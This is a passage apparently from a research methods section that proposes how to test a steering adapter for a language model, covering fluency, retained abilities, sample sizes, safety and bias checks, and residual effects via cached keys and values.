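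One could measure fluency by counting the answers that repeat themselves, switch language or reach the length limit, and by having people compare steered and unsteered answers without knowing which is which. The harm might grow over long answers, so the results should be broken down by length. Comparing runs that apply the adapter to the question only, to the first 50 tokens of the answer, or to every token would show whether repeated corrections cause the harm.

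Tests of retained abilities should cover factual knowledge, programming, instruction following and the source domain. They also need to be large. If the adapter changes the outcome on 10% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 point requires about 7,800 questions, and a loss of 2 points requires about 2,000. The small benchmarks common in steering research would miss losses of that size.

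Safety tests should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, whether it starts to refuse harmless ones, and whether its bias or readiness to agree with users changes. Some of the test requests should come from the target domain, because the adapter may affect the model differently there than in everyday conversation.

All these tests should be run at several strengths. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy improves at any strength from 1.0 to 2.5, so side effects may be a better basis for choosing a strength. Testing a random correction of the same length would show how much of the harm comes from any disturbance of that size. Testing a prompt and a properly tuned LoRA would show whether these alternatives do less harm.

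An operator could avoid many side effects by running the adapter only on questions from the target domain. In a conversation that mixes domains, some effects would persist after the adapter is switched off. Models usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, and later tokens would still attend to those computed from steered states. The software would have to recompute them without the adapter, and even then the text written under steering would remain in the conversation.
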